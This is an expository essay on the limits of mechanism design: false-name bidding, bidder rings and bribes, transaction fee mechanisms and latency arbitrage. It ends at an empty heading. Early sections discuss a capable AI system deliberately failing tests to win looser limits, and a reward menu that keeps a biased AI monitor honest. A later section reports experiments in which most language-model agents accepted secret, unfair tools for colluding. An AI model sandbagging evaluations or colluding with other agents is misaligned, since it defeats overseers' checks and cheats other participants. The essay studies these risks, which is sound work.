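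Suppose a weak system has c = 0.8 and b = 0.1, and a strong one has c = 1 and b = 0.4. The designer would like to cap the weak system at 0.8 and the strong one at 0.6. But the strong system can deliberately fail the harder tests, be mistaken for the weak one and get the looser cap. If the two systems are equally likely, the best she can do with caps is to set the same cap of about 0.71 for both, so her tests don't help her.

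If the biases are swapped, the designer would like to cap the weak system at 0.6 and the strong one at 0.9. The strong system has no reason to fail a test and the weak one can't pass it, so she does as well as if she knew which system she had. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of capabilities, testing is no better than a single cap for everyone if bias rises with capability, but lets the designer do as well as if she knew the system's capability if bias falls with it. Companies that base a model's permissions on its test results therefore need to know whether their more capable models are better or worse aligned, which the tests alone may not reveal.

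### A guarantee against a biased monitor

One result in the same paper is a worst-case guarantee in the full sense. In it, a weak AI monitor oversees a strong AI system. The monitor can see the strong system's bias but not θ. The monitor also has its own bias, and the designer knows only that this bias lies within certain limits.

The designer gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one bias the strong system might have. Each schedule also rewards two extreme actions, far outside the range from 0 to 1, just enough to tempt a strong system whose bias the schedule does not cancel. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule to suit its own preferences, the strong system will therefore sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor will lose more than it could gain. So the monitor picks the right schedule, and the strong system chooses θ. This holds for every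 bias of the monitor within the limits and every bias of the strong system on the menu.

The result depends on the monitor making no mistakes. If it underestimates the strong system's bias by 0.1, the strong system takes the extreme action in a tenth of cases. An honest monitor that is slightly wrong could therefore do more damage than a mildly biased one. The designer must also be able to measure the strong system's action exactly and ban every action not on her list.

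### An open set of actions or a closed one

Bergemann and colleagues assume that every action comes from a finite set that the designer knows, though she is uncertain which of them a given agent can carry out. She can forbid or reward only actions she has thought of. They suggest extending the approach to unknown actions in the spirit of Carroll, but leave this to future work.

They also describe their framework as "ultimately static". A long series of actions can count as a single choice, so in principle the model covers an agent that works for days. But it doesn't cover a designer who changes the rules in response to what the agent has done so far, as a company would if it noticed something odd.

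Carroll's guarantee allows for actions the designer does not know about, but it assumes that y is accurate and captures everything the principal cares about. It therefore covers a system that invents a cheaper way to serve customers, even if nobody imagined the method beforehand, but not one that exploits a fault in the software that counts the customers. The mechanism of Bergemann and colleagues would not stop that exploit either, unless the designer had already put the fault on her list.

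## One participant under several names

One omitted channel is that a bidder can sign up twice. Auction researchers have known about this since the late 1990s, and it still defeats the VCG auction. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a bid submitted under an additional identity, such as a second e-mail address, a false-name bid. Computer scientists call filling a system with invented identities a Sybil attack, a term that goes back to John Douceur's work on peer-to-peer networks.

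Strategy-proofness does not protect against a participant who uses several names, because it assumes a fixed list of participants. A bidder with two names sends two messages and collects the payoff from both. The guarantee still holds for each name alone, but it does not limit what the bidder can gain by using the names together.

### The licence sale with a false name

Suppose P still values the pair of licences at 10 but has no use for one licence alone. Its only rival, Q, values each licence at 3 and the pair at 6. If both bid honestly, P wins and pays 6, as before.

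Q instead registers as Q1 and Q2. Q1 bids 10 for the first licence, and Q2 bids 10 for the second. The operator sees three bidders and gives the licences to Q1 and Q2 because their bids total 20 and P's is 10. It then works out what each owes.

| | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best total value for the other bidders without this name | 10 (P gets both licences, or Q2 gets one) | 10 (P gets both licences, or Q1 gets one) |
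| Total value the other bidders get with this name present | 10 (Q2's report) | 10 (Q1's report) |
| Payment | 0 | 0 |

Q gets a pair it values at 6 and pays nothing. The seller's revenue falls from 6 to zero, and the value the sale creates falls from 10 to 6.

Q's two names shut P out only by acting together. When the operator works out the bill for one name, it counts the other name among "the others". If the operator removes Q1 from the calculation, Q2's bid of 10 already equals P's, so Q1 seems to cost the others nothing.

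Q can also profit with bids below 10. If both names bid the same amount b, between 5 and 10, each pays 10 − b, and Q profits whenever b is above 7.

In a second-price auction for a single item, a participant gains nothing by bidding under several names, as Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019) note in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*. Only one of the names can win, and bids under the others can only raise the price.

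A false name can also save money for a bidder that would have won anyway. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14, while a rival offers 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder pays 12. If it uses two names and each bids the true value of 7 for one good, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10. The goods still go to the bidder that values them most, so only the seller is worse off.

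### Why no auction fully solves the problem

Yokoo and colleagues assume that each bidder controls a set of identities that nobody else can use. They call a mechanism false-name-proof if it is a dominant strategy for every bidder to report its true values under one identity and submit no bids under the others.

They then proved that no false-name-proof auction for several goods always gives the goods to the bidders who value them most. To follow their argument with the licence numbers, suppose that such an auction exists.

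1. P offers 10 for the pair, and two unrelated bidders want one licence each, which is worth 8 to them. They must win, because 16 is more than 10. Either of them would still have won with any bid above 2, so neither can owe more than 2. Otherwise it would do better to bid lower.
2. One bidder now takes the place of those two and values each licence at 8 and the pair at 16. It must win both licences. It could pose as the two bidders and pay at most 4, so it can't owe more than 4 under its own name either.
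3. Q, with its values of 3 and 6, now takes that bidder's place. P must win, because 10 is more than 6. But if Q claims to value each licence at 8, it gets both for at most 4 and gains at least 2.

Q therefore has a reason to lie, which contradicts the assumption that honesty was a dominant strategy.

In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) studied how much value a designer has to give up to make an auction false-name-proof. They looked for the set of bids for which an auction achieves the smallest fraction of the highest possible total value. With m different goods, no false-name-proof auction that meets a few conditions can guarantee a fraction above 2/(m + 1), which is two thirds for two goods, a half for three, and less than a tenth for twenty.

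In the bad case for two licences, P offers 10 for the pair, bidder A offers just under 10 for the first, and bidder B offers just under 5 for the second. The licences are worth almost 15 in total to A and B, but the auction has to give both licences to P.

The proof first shows that P must beat A when B is absent. Suppose adding B changed that result. If A won and B lost, A could have invented B in order to win. If B won, it would pay less than 5 even if it had bid almost 10, since it could have made its original, lower bid instead. The auction treats the goods alike, so A would also pay less than 5 if B bid almost 10. A could then invent a B that bids almost 10 and get both licences for less than the first is worth to it. With more goods, the proof adds more bidders like B, one at a time.

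The conditions are that the auction uses no randomness, treats all goods and bidders alike, and never charges a bidder more than its reported value. A bidder that wins everything and values it highly enough must also still win everything when the seller adds a good that nobody else wants. Iwasaki and colleagues say that every false-name-proof auction they know of satisfies this last condition.

A seller can achieve false-name-proofness simply by selling all the goods as one bundle in a second-price auction. This works perfectly in the licence sale, since P wins and pays 6. But with m goods, it guarantees only 1/m of the best possible total value, because m bidders who each want a different good may each value it almost as highly as the winner values the whole bundle. Iwasaki and colleagues also designed an auction that guarantees 2/(m + 1), provided that every bidder wants one particular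 bundle and nothing less.

These are worst cases, and some designs do much better on average. *A robust open ascending-price multi-unit auction protocol against false-name bids* (2005) describes an auction of identical units in which honest bidding is an equilibrium even when bidders can use false names. In simulations, the auction came close to the highest possible total value.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that the VCG auction itself is safe when the goods are substitutes, meaning roughly that a bidder who wants a good still wants it when the price of another good goes up. Identical items meet this condition if each extra one is worth less to a buyer than the one before. P's licences don't meet it, because P drops both if one becomes too expensive. The operator would also have to refuse bids that break the condition, whatever the bidders' true values are. A slightly weaker condition, that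 each extra good adds less value the more a bidder already has, isn't enough, according to an example cited in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022).

### When a false name backfires

Q's plan is risky. Suppose a third bidder, R, offers 4 for either licence. Without Q1, the others' winning bids would total 14 (10 from Q2 and 4 from R) instead of 10, so Q1 pays the difference of 4. Q2 pays 4 for the same reason. Q therefore pays 8 for a pair worth 6, because each of its names is charged in full for keeping out R.

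Gafni and colleagues asked when this risk is large enough to keep bidders honest. In their model, a VCG auction sells two identical items, and each bidder wants either one item or both together. A bidder knows its own type but only the probabilities of its rivals' types. With two bidders, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium for any distribution of values if each bidder wants a single item with probability at least two thirds.

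With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution. For several distributions in a common family, the threshold is well below 1, so honesty remains a good strategy in many plausible markets. Gafni and colleagues found that the threshold rises with the number of bidders, so a larger crowd does not make false names less useful.

Their result is a good reason not to abandon the VCG auction over an example like Q's, but it is much less reassuring about strategists that plan better than people do. In this model, honest bidding is best only on average, for a bidder that can't tell whether someone like R will turn up. A system that can forecast who will bid could use false names only in the sales where they would be profitable. Such forecasts would be worthless if bidders couldn't easily create false names, because honest bidding would then be a dominant strategy.

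*Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* points out that many other reassuring results assume bidders never overbid, meaning that they avoid any strategy that could lose them money in some circumstances. Q has to overbid to beat P, because its two bids must total more than 10 for a pair worth 6. A cautious person might not risk this, but a bidder confident in its forecast has less reason to avoid it.

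### Charging for each name

The operator could charge a fee for each name. In the licence sale, a fee of 3 removes Q's profit, but it also keeps out any honest bidder that expects to gain less than 3. A sale with stakes a hundred times higher needs a fee a hundred times higher, so the designer has to estimate how much an attack could earn. Worst-case design was supposed to avoid relying on that kind of knowledge.

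Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, worked out such a fee for a large exchange where participants trade bundles of goods without money. The exchange sets artificial prices from everyone's reports. As it grows, each name has less influence on these prices, so its gain from lying shrinks towards zero. But Nag showed that this guarantee applies to names, not to their owners. If one owner keeps a fixed share of all names, say a tenth, and can gain at all by shifting the mix of reports, the owner's gain doesn't shrink however large the exchange becomes.

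To deter an owner from holding k names among n, the cost of those names must be at least

k·K·n^(−1/2 + ε) + C·k/n.

The first term covers what each name could gain from its own lies, and the second covers the owner's power to move prices. K and C depend on the market, and ε is a small positive number. The result requires prices to be unique and to respond smoothly to changes in the reports, which Nag assumes rather than derives from the mechanism. A designer would still have to estimate K and C.

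The operator can't determine an owner's share from its account records either. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people with 10 each, one of whom splits her money into accounts of 9 and 1. Measured inequality rises, although each person still has 10. The paper proves that any measure of inequality that extra accounts can't distort depends only on total wealth, so it can't show how that wealth is divided.

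### Deposits and auctions built for cheap names

A deposit has a different purpose, since the honest bidder gets it back. In the licence sale, it would stop only attackers who were short of cash. If every name had to deposit its bid, Q would need 20 in cash for the length of the auction and would then get all of it back.

Deposits are much more effective if the auction rules fit them. In a clinching auction, the price per unit rises gradually. Once a bidder's rivals together can no longer afford all the remaining units, the bidder buys the rest at the current price. Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan described a version for bidders with fixed budgets in 2008. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, proved that a bidder in this auction can't gain by splitting into any finite number of names,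 whatever values those names report, as long as their declared budgets total no more than the bidder's real budget.

A deposit enforces this condition without anyone having to find out which names belong to the same participant. Ten names that declare 10 each must deposit 100 in total, the same as one name that declares 100. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility proof of Yokoo and colleagues, because the good is divisible and each unit is worth the same to a bidder however many it gets, so no bidder needs a complete set as P does.

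Zhang and colleagues extended the method to exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain and trade two assets with anyone at prices set by a formula. Their guarantee for these exchanges holds only if every submitted bid reaches the mechanism. They also proved that if traders can declare more money than they have, no rule that doesn't use randomness can both prevent manipulation and meet even a weak standard of efficiency.

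Randomness can also help. In *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sales that spread through a social network. Buyers in these sales can earn rewards for inviting others, so they may invent people to invite. The team cites a proof that if such a sale uses no randomness, resists invented buyers and never costs the seller money, its result can be arbitrarily bad. Their own rule chooses the winner by chance. In the simplest case, the buyers form a chain and have values between 0 and 1. Each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to the amount by which its bid exceeds the highest bid before it, and the first buyer wins with the remaining probability.

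If the values along the chain are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the winner's value averages 0.72, while older rules give the item to the first buyer, who values it at 0.2. A buyer who adds fake buyers with rising bids gains nothing, because together they have the same chance of winning as a single name with the highest of those bids. The proof assumes that no real buyer except the attacker can invite a fake one, so it would not cover a fake persona convincing enough to get an invitation from a stranger.

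### Checking who is behind a name

An auctioneer can verify bidders' identities without changing the auction rules. A government that sells a few telecoms licences can ask each bidder for company papers and a list of its owners. This works only if ownership is visible, and people already hide wealth in shell companies that seem unrelated. If the bidders are AI agents, the government also needs a reliable way to link each agent to its owner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

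Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a human who hasn't enrolled before, ideally without revealing who they are. It suits systems that give everyone an equal share, such as a vote or a free allowance. It relies on people not enrolling twice or renting out their credentials to someone running many agents. It is of little use in a market where most bidders are companies.

### When copies cost almost nothing

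Bidding under false names used to take work, because someone had to open an account for each name, place its bids and make it look like a different person. An AI agent can do all of this, and its owner can run as many copies as the operator will register.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, shows how quickly participants can acquire many names. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, and its database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. These commonly cited figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a post by the cloud security company Wiz, which had found the database open to anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* relies on the same count.

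The 17,000 are owner accounts, which nobody had matched to real people, so the number of people may be lower. The average also doesn't show how many agents the largest owners had. Wiz found no limit on the rate of registration, so a short program could have added millions more. Some of the "agents" may not have been AI, because the site had no way to distinguish an agent from "a human with a script", as Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Moltbook wasn't an auction, and its figures aren't evidence of false-name bidding, but they show what can happen when people can easily register many names and nobody checks them.

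Because AI agents are easy to copy, any remedy that relies on registration being tedious is weaker. Easy copying also makes it easier for one owner to keep a large share of the names as a market grows, and the guarantee that Nag studied breaks down in that case. The clinching auction holds up better because its proof covers any finite number of names and copying an agent doesn't copy its money. Verifying ownership also still works, although it can't prevent separate owners from coordinating their agents.

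Moltbook's database also exposed the secret tokens that the site used to recognise each agent, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Yokoo and colleagues assume that no bidder can use another's identity, so even a false-name-proof auction would offer no guarantee against a bidder that steals its rivals' tokens and bids in their names.

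## Side deals and collusion among participants

Checking who owns each bidder doesn't help if separate owners agree to act together. Auction researchers call bidders who do this a ring or a cartel. Their agreement is a side deal because they make it outside the mechanism. Strategy-proofness doesn't protect against it, because it guarantees only that a participant can't gain by misreporting alone.

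### Two losing bidders who win for nothing

P again values the two licences at 10 as a pair and has no use for one alone. Its rivals are now A and B, two separate companies that each want one licence and value it at 3. If all three bid honestly, P wins and pays 6.

If A and B instead each bid 10 for a different licence, they both win and pay nothing, just as Q did when it placed the same bids under its two names. Each company gains 3, and the seller's revenue falls from 6 to zero.

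Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the same example with larger values of $2 billion for the pair and $0.5 billion for each single licence. They argue that sellers hardly ever use the VCG auction partly because even bidders who ought to lose can profit by colluding.

Unlike Q, which controlled both of its names, A and B have to trust each other. If A breaks its promise and bids its true value of 3, the two companies still beat P by 13 to 10, and A still pays nothing, but B now pays 10 − 3 = 7 for a licence worth 3. A does equally well either way, so it has no incentive to overstate its value as B needs it to.

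The trick works because P wants both licences or neither. If P valued each licence at 5 on its own, A and B would each have to pay 5 for a licence worth 3 to them. Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders can't profit from this trick when every bidder regards the goods as substitutes. That condition doesn't stop bidders who would have won anyway from colluding to pay less.

### A cartel that needs no enforcement

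In bid rotation, members of a bidding ring take turns winning while the others stay out or bid low. Suppose a seller offers a single licence that M values at 10, N at 8 and an outsider at 4. M and N form a ring, and it is M's turn to win.

Suppose M and N form a ring in a second-price auction for a licence that M values at 10, N at 8, and the next-highest bidder at 4. If everyone bids their true value, M pays 8 and gains 2. If N stays out, M pays 4 and gains 6. N could cheat by bidding more than 10, but it would then pay 10 for a licence worth 8 to it. N therefore has no reason to cheat, and the ring needs no threats or contracts.

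In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, M benefits from the deal only if it lowers its bid to just above 4. N can then bid 5, win, and gain 3. In a second-price auction, M can keep N out by bidding its full value, because it doesn't have to pay that bid. The same feature makes the second-price auction strategy-proof.

Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, argued that collusion is easier to sustain in open ascending auctions, where the designated winner can answer any rival bid, and suggested that this might explain why sellers so often use sealed first-price bids. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, proved that a ring that includes only some of the bidders and can't control what its members bid can end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

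A ring also has to find out which member values the item most, and Marshall and Marx show that it can do so by running what is in effect its own second-price auction. Each member reports its value to an organiser, and only the one with the highest report bids seriously. That member pays the organiser what the member with the second-highest report could have expected to gain as the ring's only bidder. The organiser gives every member an equal share of the average payment, and fixes that share in advance so that nobody can raise it by lying. In the example, N would have gained 8 − 4 = 4, so M pays 4. If the share is 2, M gains 4 and N gains 2, compared with 2 and 0 if they had competed.

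A ring that controls its members' bids can end competition in both formats. Bidders who hand their bidding to the same software provider give it this kind of control. False names help the seller in this case, at least in a first-price auction, because a member can register under another name and outbid its own ring.

### Repeated sales and human cartels

Repetition weakens the first-price auction's advantage against collusion. Hinloopen and Onderstal (2010), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, calculate the effect in a simple case. Three bidders all value an item at 10, and everyone knows this. If they all bid zero and leave the winner to chance, each earns 3⅓ per round on average. A bidder who cheats by bidding 1 earns 9 in that round, but the others then return to competing, and everyone averages ⅓ per round afterwards. Cheating is unprofitable if a bidder cares about the next round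 at least 65 per cent as much as the present one. This threshold is 75 per cent when a ring names one winner in advance, and zero in an ascending auction.

Aoyagi (2003) showed that sufficiently patient bidders can sustain bid rotation in repeated first-price auctions when their values are private. An AI agent that takes part in thousands of sales a day may be this patient, because it has little reason to value the next sale less than the current one.

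Hinloopen and Onderstal tested the prediction on 84 students, who played 40 rounds in fixed groups of three. In 15 of the groups, the students could vote each round to form a cartel. If all three agreed, a computer picked the intended winner, who paid the others 2.5 points each, but nothing stopped the others from bidding anyway. About nine in ten students voted for a cartel in each format. Among those who had agreed to stay out, 18 per cent bid in the ascending auction and 34 per cent in the first-price auction, though with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Cartels broke down towards the end only in the first-price auction, as the theory predicts, because a student who cheats in the last round gives up no future gains from the cartel.

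People also keep deals that, in theory, they should break. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv (2017) ran one-off sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory. When bidders could only talk to one another, prices fell slightly. When they could also pay one another, more than 70 per cent of the auctions ended at about the lowest possible price, even though their promises were not binding. Results were similar in first-price and second-price auctions. A more calculating bidder would cheat in a one-off first-price auction, so that format may protect a seller better against capable AI systems than against people, provided that the sale is a one-off.

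### Group strategy-proofness

Designers have tried to extend strategy-proofness to groups. A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together in a way that benefits one member without hurting another. The second-price auction is not group strategy-proof, because N's decision to stay out benefits M without hurting N.

The definition of group strategy-proofness assumes that members can't pay one another. Suppose the seller sets a price of 5 and offers the licence to N first and to M only if N declines. This rule is group strategy-proof (leaving ties aside), because N gives up a gain of 3 if it declines. But M would gain 5 from the licence, so it can pay N 4 to decline, and both are better off.

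*Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) therefore proposes a stronger definition. A mechanism is t-truthful if no group of up to t participants can raise its *total* payoff by misreporting, whatever the others bid. The paper studies settings where each participant either gets what they want or doesn't, as in the sale of a single licence. Even for pairs, the only mechanisms that meet this definition are posted prices, where the seller makes each participant a take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. With one licence, she would have to choose in advance whether to offer it to M or N.

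Their proof shows why bribes are so hard to rule out. Suppose participant i has value v but bids b, and let x be its chance of winning, which depends on its bid. In a mechanism that rewards honesty, the lie costs i at most

(b − v) × (x(b) − x(v)).

Another participant, j, can't gain more than this from the lie, or j could pay i to tell it. We can split the move from v to b into k equal steps and treat each step as a lie by someone whose true value is where the step starts. The limits on j's gain from all the steps add up to 1/k of the expression above. Since k can be as large as we like, j's gain must be zero, so j's payoff can't depend on i's bid.

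A participant loses almost nothing by lying slightly. If the lie noticeably affects someone else, a bribe could leave both better off. Schummer (2000) had reached a similar result in *Manipulation through Bribes* by asking when one participant could pay another to misreport.

Posted prices can cost a seller much of her revenue when she doesn't know what buyers will pay. Suppose she sells software that she can copy for free, and each buyer's value is between 1 and 100. Goldberg and Hartline prove that no posted-price rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee her more than about 22 per cent of what the best single price would have earned.

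They also offer a way to soften the requirement. The seller can estimate demand from the bids, blur the estimate at random, and set the price from the result. A small group of colluding bidders then rarely affects the price. This works only if each group is small compared with the market, and the designer has to know roughly how large a group could be. A single owner bidding under hundreds of names could exceed the designer's limit.

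### The best price when bidders may collude

The results so far concern rules under which no ring can gain. In *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, Wu (2025) instead accepts that bidders may collude and looks for the auction with the highest guaranteed revenue. The seller of a single item knows the distribution of the bidders' values but not what a ring can do, which may include coordinating bids, passing the item from one member to another, or making payments among its members. She assumes only that members can't directly observe one another's private information, receive no outside subsidy, and collude only if it gives them a higher average payoff than playing by the rules.

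The seller's best auction combines a fixed price with a knockout auction among the bidders to decide who may buy at that price. Bidding rings usually run such a knockout themselves before a sale. When the seller runs it for them, honest bidding becomes more rewarding, so fewer kinds of collusion benefit the bidders.

Suppose ten bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Wu's formula gives a best price of about 0.79, which brings in 0.72 on average. A second-price auction with the usual minimum price of 0.5 would bring in about 0.82 if the bidders were honest, but only 0.50 if they all colluded. So protecting against collusion costs the seller about an eighth of her revenue if nobody was going to collude.

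Wu contrasts this with results by Yeon-Koo Che, Jinwoo Kim and Gregory Pavlov, who found conditions under which collusion costs the seller nothing. Their bidders decide whether to collude in each sale after learning their values. Wu's bidders have a standing arrangement and judge it by its average results, which is closer to the situation of software agents that meet in the same market every day.

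### Deals with the operator

A participant can also make a side deal with the operator, and blockchains are a clear example. A blockchain records transactions in batches called blocks, which have limited space, so users bid fees to have their transactions included. The operator is whoever assembles the block. A transaction fee mechanism specifies which transactions go in, what each user pays, and how much of that the operator keeps, and the system may destroy the rest.

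The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proposed that such a mechanism should be proof against off-chain agreements, meaning that the operator and a group of users could do as well by choosing suitable bids in the auction as by any private arrangement. A first-price auction meets this standard if the operator keeps the fees, because any private payment could have been a bid. It fails if the system destroys the fees, because a user who would have bid 8 can bid zero and privately pay the operator 4, leaving each better off by 4.

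Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, charges a base fee and destroys it. The fee depends on how full earlier blocks were, so no deal about the current block can lower it. As long as the block has room for everyone willing to pay the fee, the fee acts as a posted price.

Trouble starts when there isn't enough room. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved that a transaction fee mechanism can't do anything useful if it meets three conditions:

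1. Block space is limited.
2. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for every user.
3. The operator and a single user can never raise their joint payoff above what honest behaviour would give them.

Even when rules can use randomness, the only mechanism that meets all three requirements never includes any transaction and pays the operator nothing. The theorem assumes that users never pay more than they bid and that the operator's income comes out of their payments.

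Goldberg and Hartline's argument about bribes gives the first half of a proof. With the operator in the place of participant j, the argument implies that the operator's income can't depend on any user's bid. The operator would earn nothing if every user bid zero, so it must always earn nothing.

Now suppose a user who values inclusion at 10 would gain 6 as the only bidder. If two such users bid for a block with room for one, their gains can't total more than 10, so at least one of them gains 5 or less. That user can pay the operator to ignore the other's bid. The user and operator then gain 6 between them, and the operator loses no income by agreeing. With enough users, the same argument rules out smaller gains for a lone bidder.

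Chung and Shi's third condition is stricter than Roughgarden's because it takes honest bidding as the benchmark instead of the best bids the parties could choose. It arguably also counts deals that would never happen, since a user might not trust the operator or might lie to the operator about the user's value. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, count only deals that every party would willingly join and carry out honestly. With a single bidder, the mechanisms that resist such deals and reward honesty are still exactly the posted prices that aren't too high.

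### Learning algorithms and language models

These theorems show when a deal would pay. Whether software finds such deals, and takes them, is a matter for experiment.

In the best-known early study of collusion among learning programs, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple programs repeatedly set prices against one another in a simulated market. Each program kept a score of what its past prices had earned and had no other information about the market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude, yet they learned to charge prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price.

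Later studies replaced these programs with large language models. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also arrived at high prices. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that language models acting as sellers could coordinate in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether a model would accept an offer of the means to collude. They used two four-player games, a bluffing card game and one in which players compete for apples but must also keep a shared river clean. They offered a player either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the two of them. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the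 chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98 per cent of the time, often while acknowledging that they were unfair. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. When the researchers removed the wording about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the channel in 58 per cent of cases and the hints in 90 per cent. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutrally worded offer.

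The refusals are hard to interpret. Claude also turned down two tools that were openly available to every player, so it may have been wary of the offer rather than the unfairness. Qwen accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones.

Part of the willingness came from the instructions. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time instead of always, though it still accepted every private channel. The eight open-weight models accepted or refused exactly as before.

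One model's refusal can also protect the others. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude as its partner for the hints, and because Claude always declined, only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. In games among four small open models, alliances did form, and their members coordinated against the other players and scored higher.

To collude, a model must also find a partner that will collude too. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models can work out which other participant is a colluder in a discussion that everyone can see.

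A designer can give colluders a reason to report one another. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that pays agents for reporting collusion and fines those they name, out of deposits that every agent makes on joining. In tests with simulated and physical robots, the scheme broke up most collusion without slowing the work. Liu, Chen and colleagues expect colluders to respond by demanding collateral that members would lose if they reported the others. The scheme also needs an honest manager and verified identities, so it remains vulnerable to dishonest operators and false names.

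### From the laboratory to real markets

None of these experiments took place in a real market. Calvano's programs faced the same rivals for a very long time in a market that hardly changed, whereas real sellers face new competitors and shifting demand. Zeng and Rudzicz offered each model a ready-made tool to accept or decline. Accepting it in a game that rewards bluffing is very different from organising a cartel in an auction, where a company faces fines and its managers may go to prison.

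This doubt is worth taking seriously because the results of human experiments depend heavily on the set-up. Hinloopen and Onderstal note that people in laboratory auctions rarely collude unless they can communicate, and that if anything they bid too aggressively. Yet Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, found that bidders in repeated sales of several items often kept prices low without communicating. Bidders in American spectrum auctions even used their bids to signal to one another.

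Real cartels are nonetheless well documented. Hinloopen and Onderstal cite rings in road building and school milk supply, both of which bid in first-price auctions, and a ring of stamp dealers that held some 1,700 knockouts to decide who would bid and what the others would receive. First-price auctions, the format that best resists one-off collusion, therefore did not prevent collusion among companies that met repeatedly.

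How often AI bidders would do the same is unknown, and court records may be slow to show it. Regulators have traditionally looked for an explicit agreement, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), but programs that separately learn to keep prices high may never make one. A seller can limit her losses without knowing how common collusion is by setting a sensible minimum price. Even if every bidder joins the ring, she still gets that price whenever one of them is willing to pay it.

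## Speed and the order in which messages arrive

A participant can also gain by acting early, without using a false identity or colluding. In the theory, a mechanism's outcome depends only on the combination of messages, not on the order in which they arrive. Most operating markets process messages one at a time, so the same messages can produce a different outcome in a different order. The theory therefore omits arrival time as a way to influence the outcome.

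Most stock exchanges use a continuous limit order book. A limit order specifies a share, a quantity, a price and whether to buy or sell. If a new buy order's price is at least that of a waiting sell order, the exchange carries out the trade at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order waits in the book, where anyone can trade with it until its sender cancels it. The exchange processes orders and cancellations strictly in sequence, even when they arrive a millionth of a second apart.

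### How latency arbitrage works

Latency arbitrage is profit from acting on public information a moment before others can react. Suppose a share is worth 100 pence, and a trading firm offers to sell one at 101 and to buy one at 99. The gap between the two prices is the spread, and the firm earns a penny whenever an ordinary investor accepts either offer. Nine other firms, all equally fast, watch the same market.

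1. The price of a related asset, such as a futures contract on the whole stock index, jumps. Every firm can see that the share is now worth 110.
2. The offer to sell at 101 is out of date, but it is still in the book.
3. The nine rivals each send an order to buy at 101, and the quoting firm sends a cancellation.
4. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is a rival's order, that rival gains 9 pence, the quoting firm loses 9, and everyone else is too late.

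The quoting firm cancels in time once in ten jumps, so it loses 8.1 pence per jump on average. If nine investors trade with it between one jump and the next, it earns 9 pence from them and is left with 0.9. Each rival also earns 0.9 pence on average, from its one chance in ten of gaining 9. With a narrower spread, the firm would do better to stop quoting and join the rivals. Investors therefore pay for the race through the spread, although they take no part in it. If nobody could trade against out-of-date quotes, and quoting had no other costs, competition would push the spread in this market down to zero.

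### Why more speed doesn't remove the profit

Rivals usually compete an easy profit away by offering better prices. Here a rival gains nothing by offering 105 for the share, because the exchange gives it to whoever's order arrived first and charges 101. If every firm doubles its speed, the race ends sooner but the winner still makes 9 pence.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found this pattern in exchange data. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to capture the opportunities, but had not made them smaller or rarer. Firms spend their profits on getting faster, using microwave links, undersea cables and computers housed next to the exchange's own. If each of the ten firms spends 0.9 pence per jump on equipment, none of them makes any money, and investors still pay 9 pence.

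A participant that is slightly faster than the others wins every race and takes the whole 9 pence. In the second-price auction, by contrast, a bidder gains nothing from reacting faster or forecasting better.

### What the London data show

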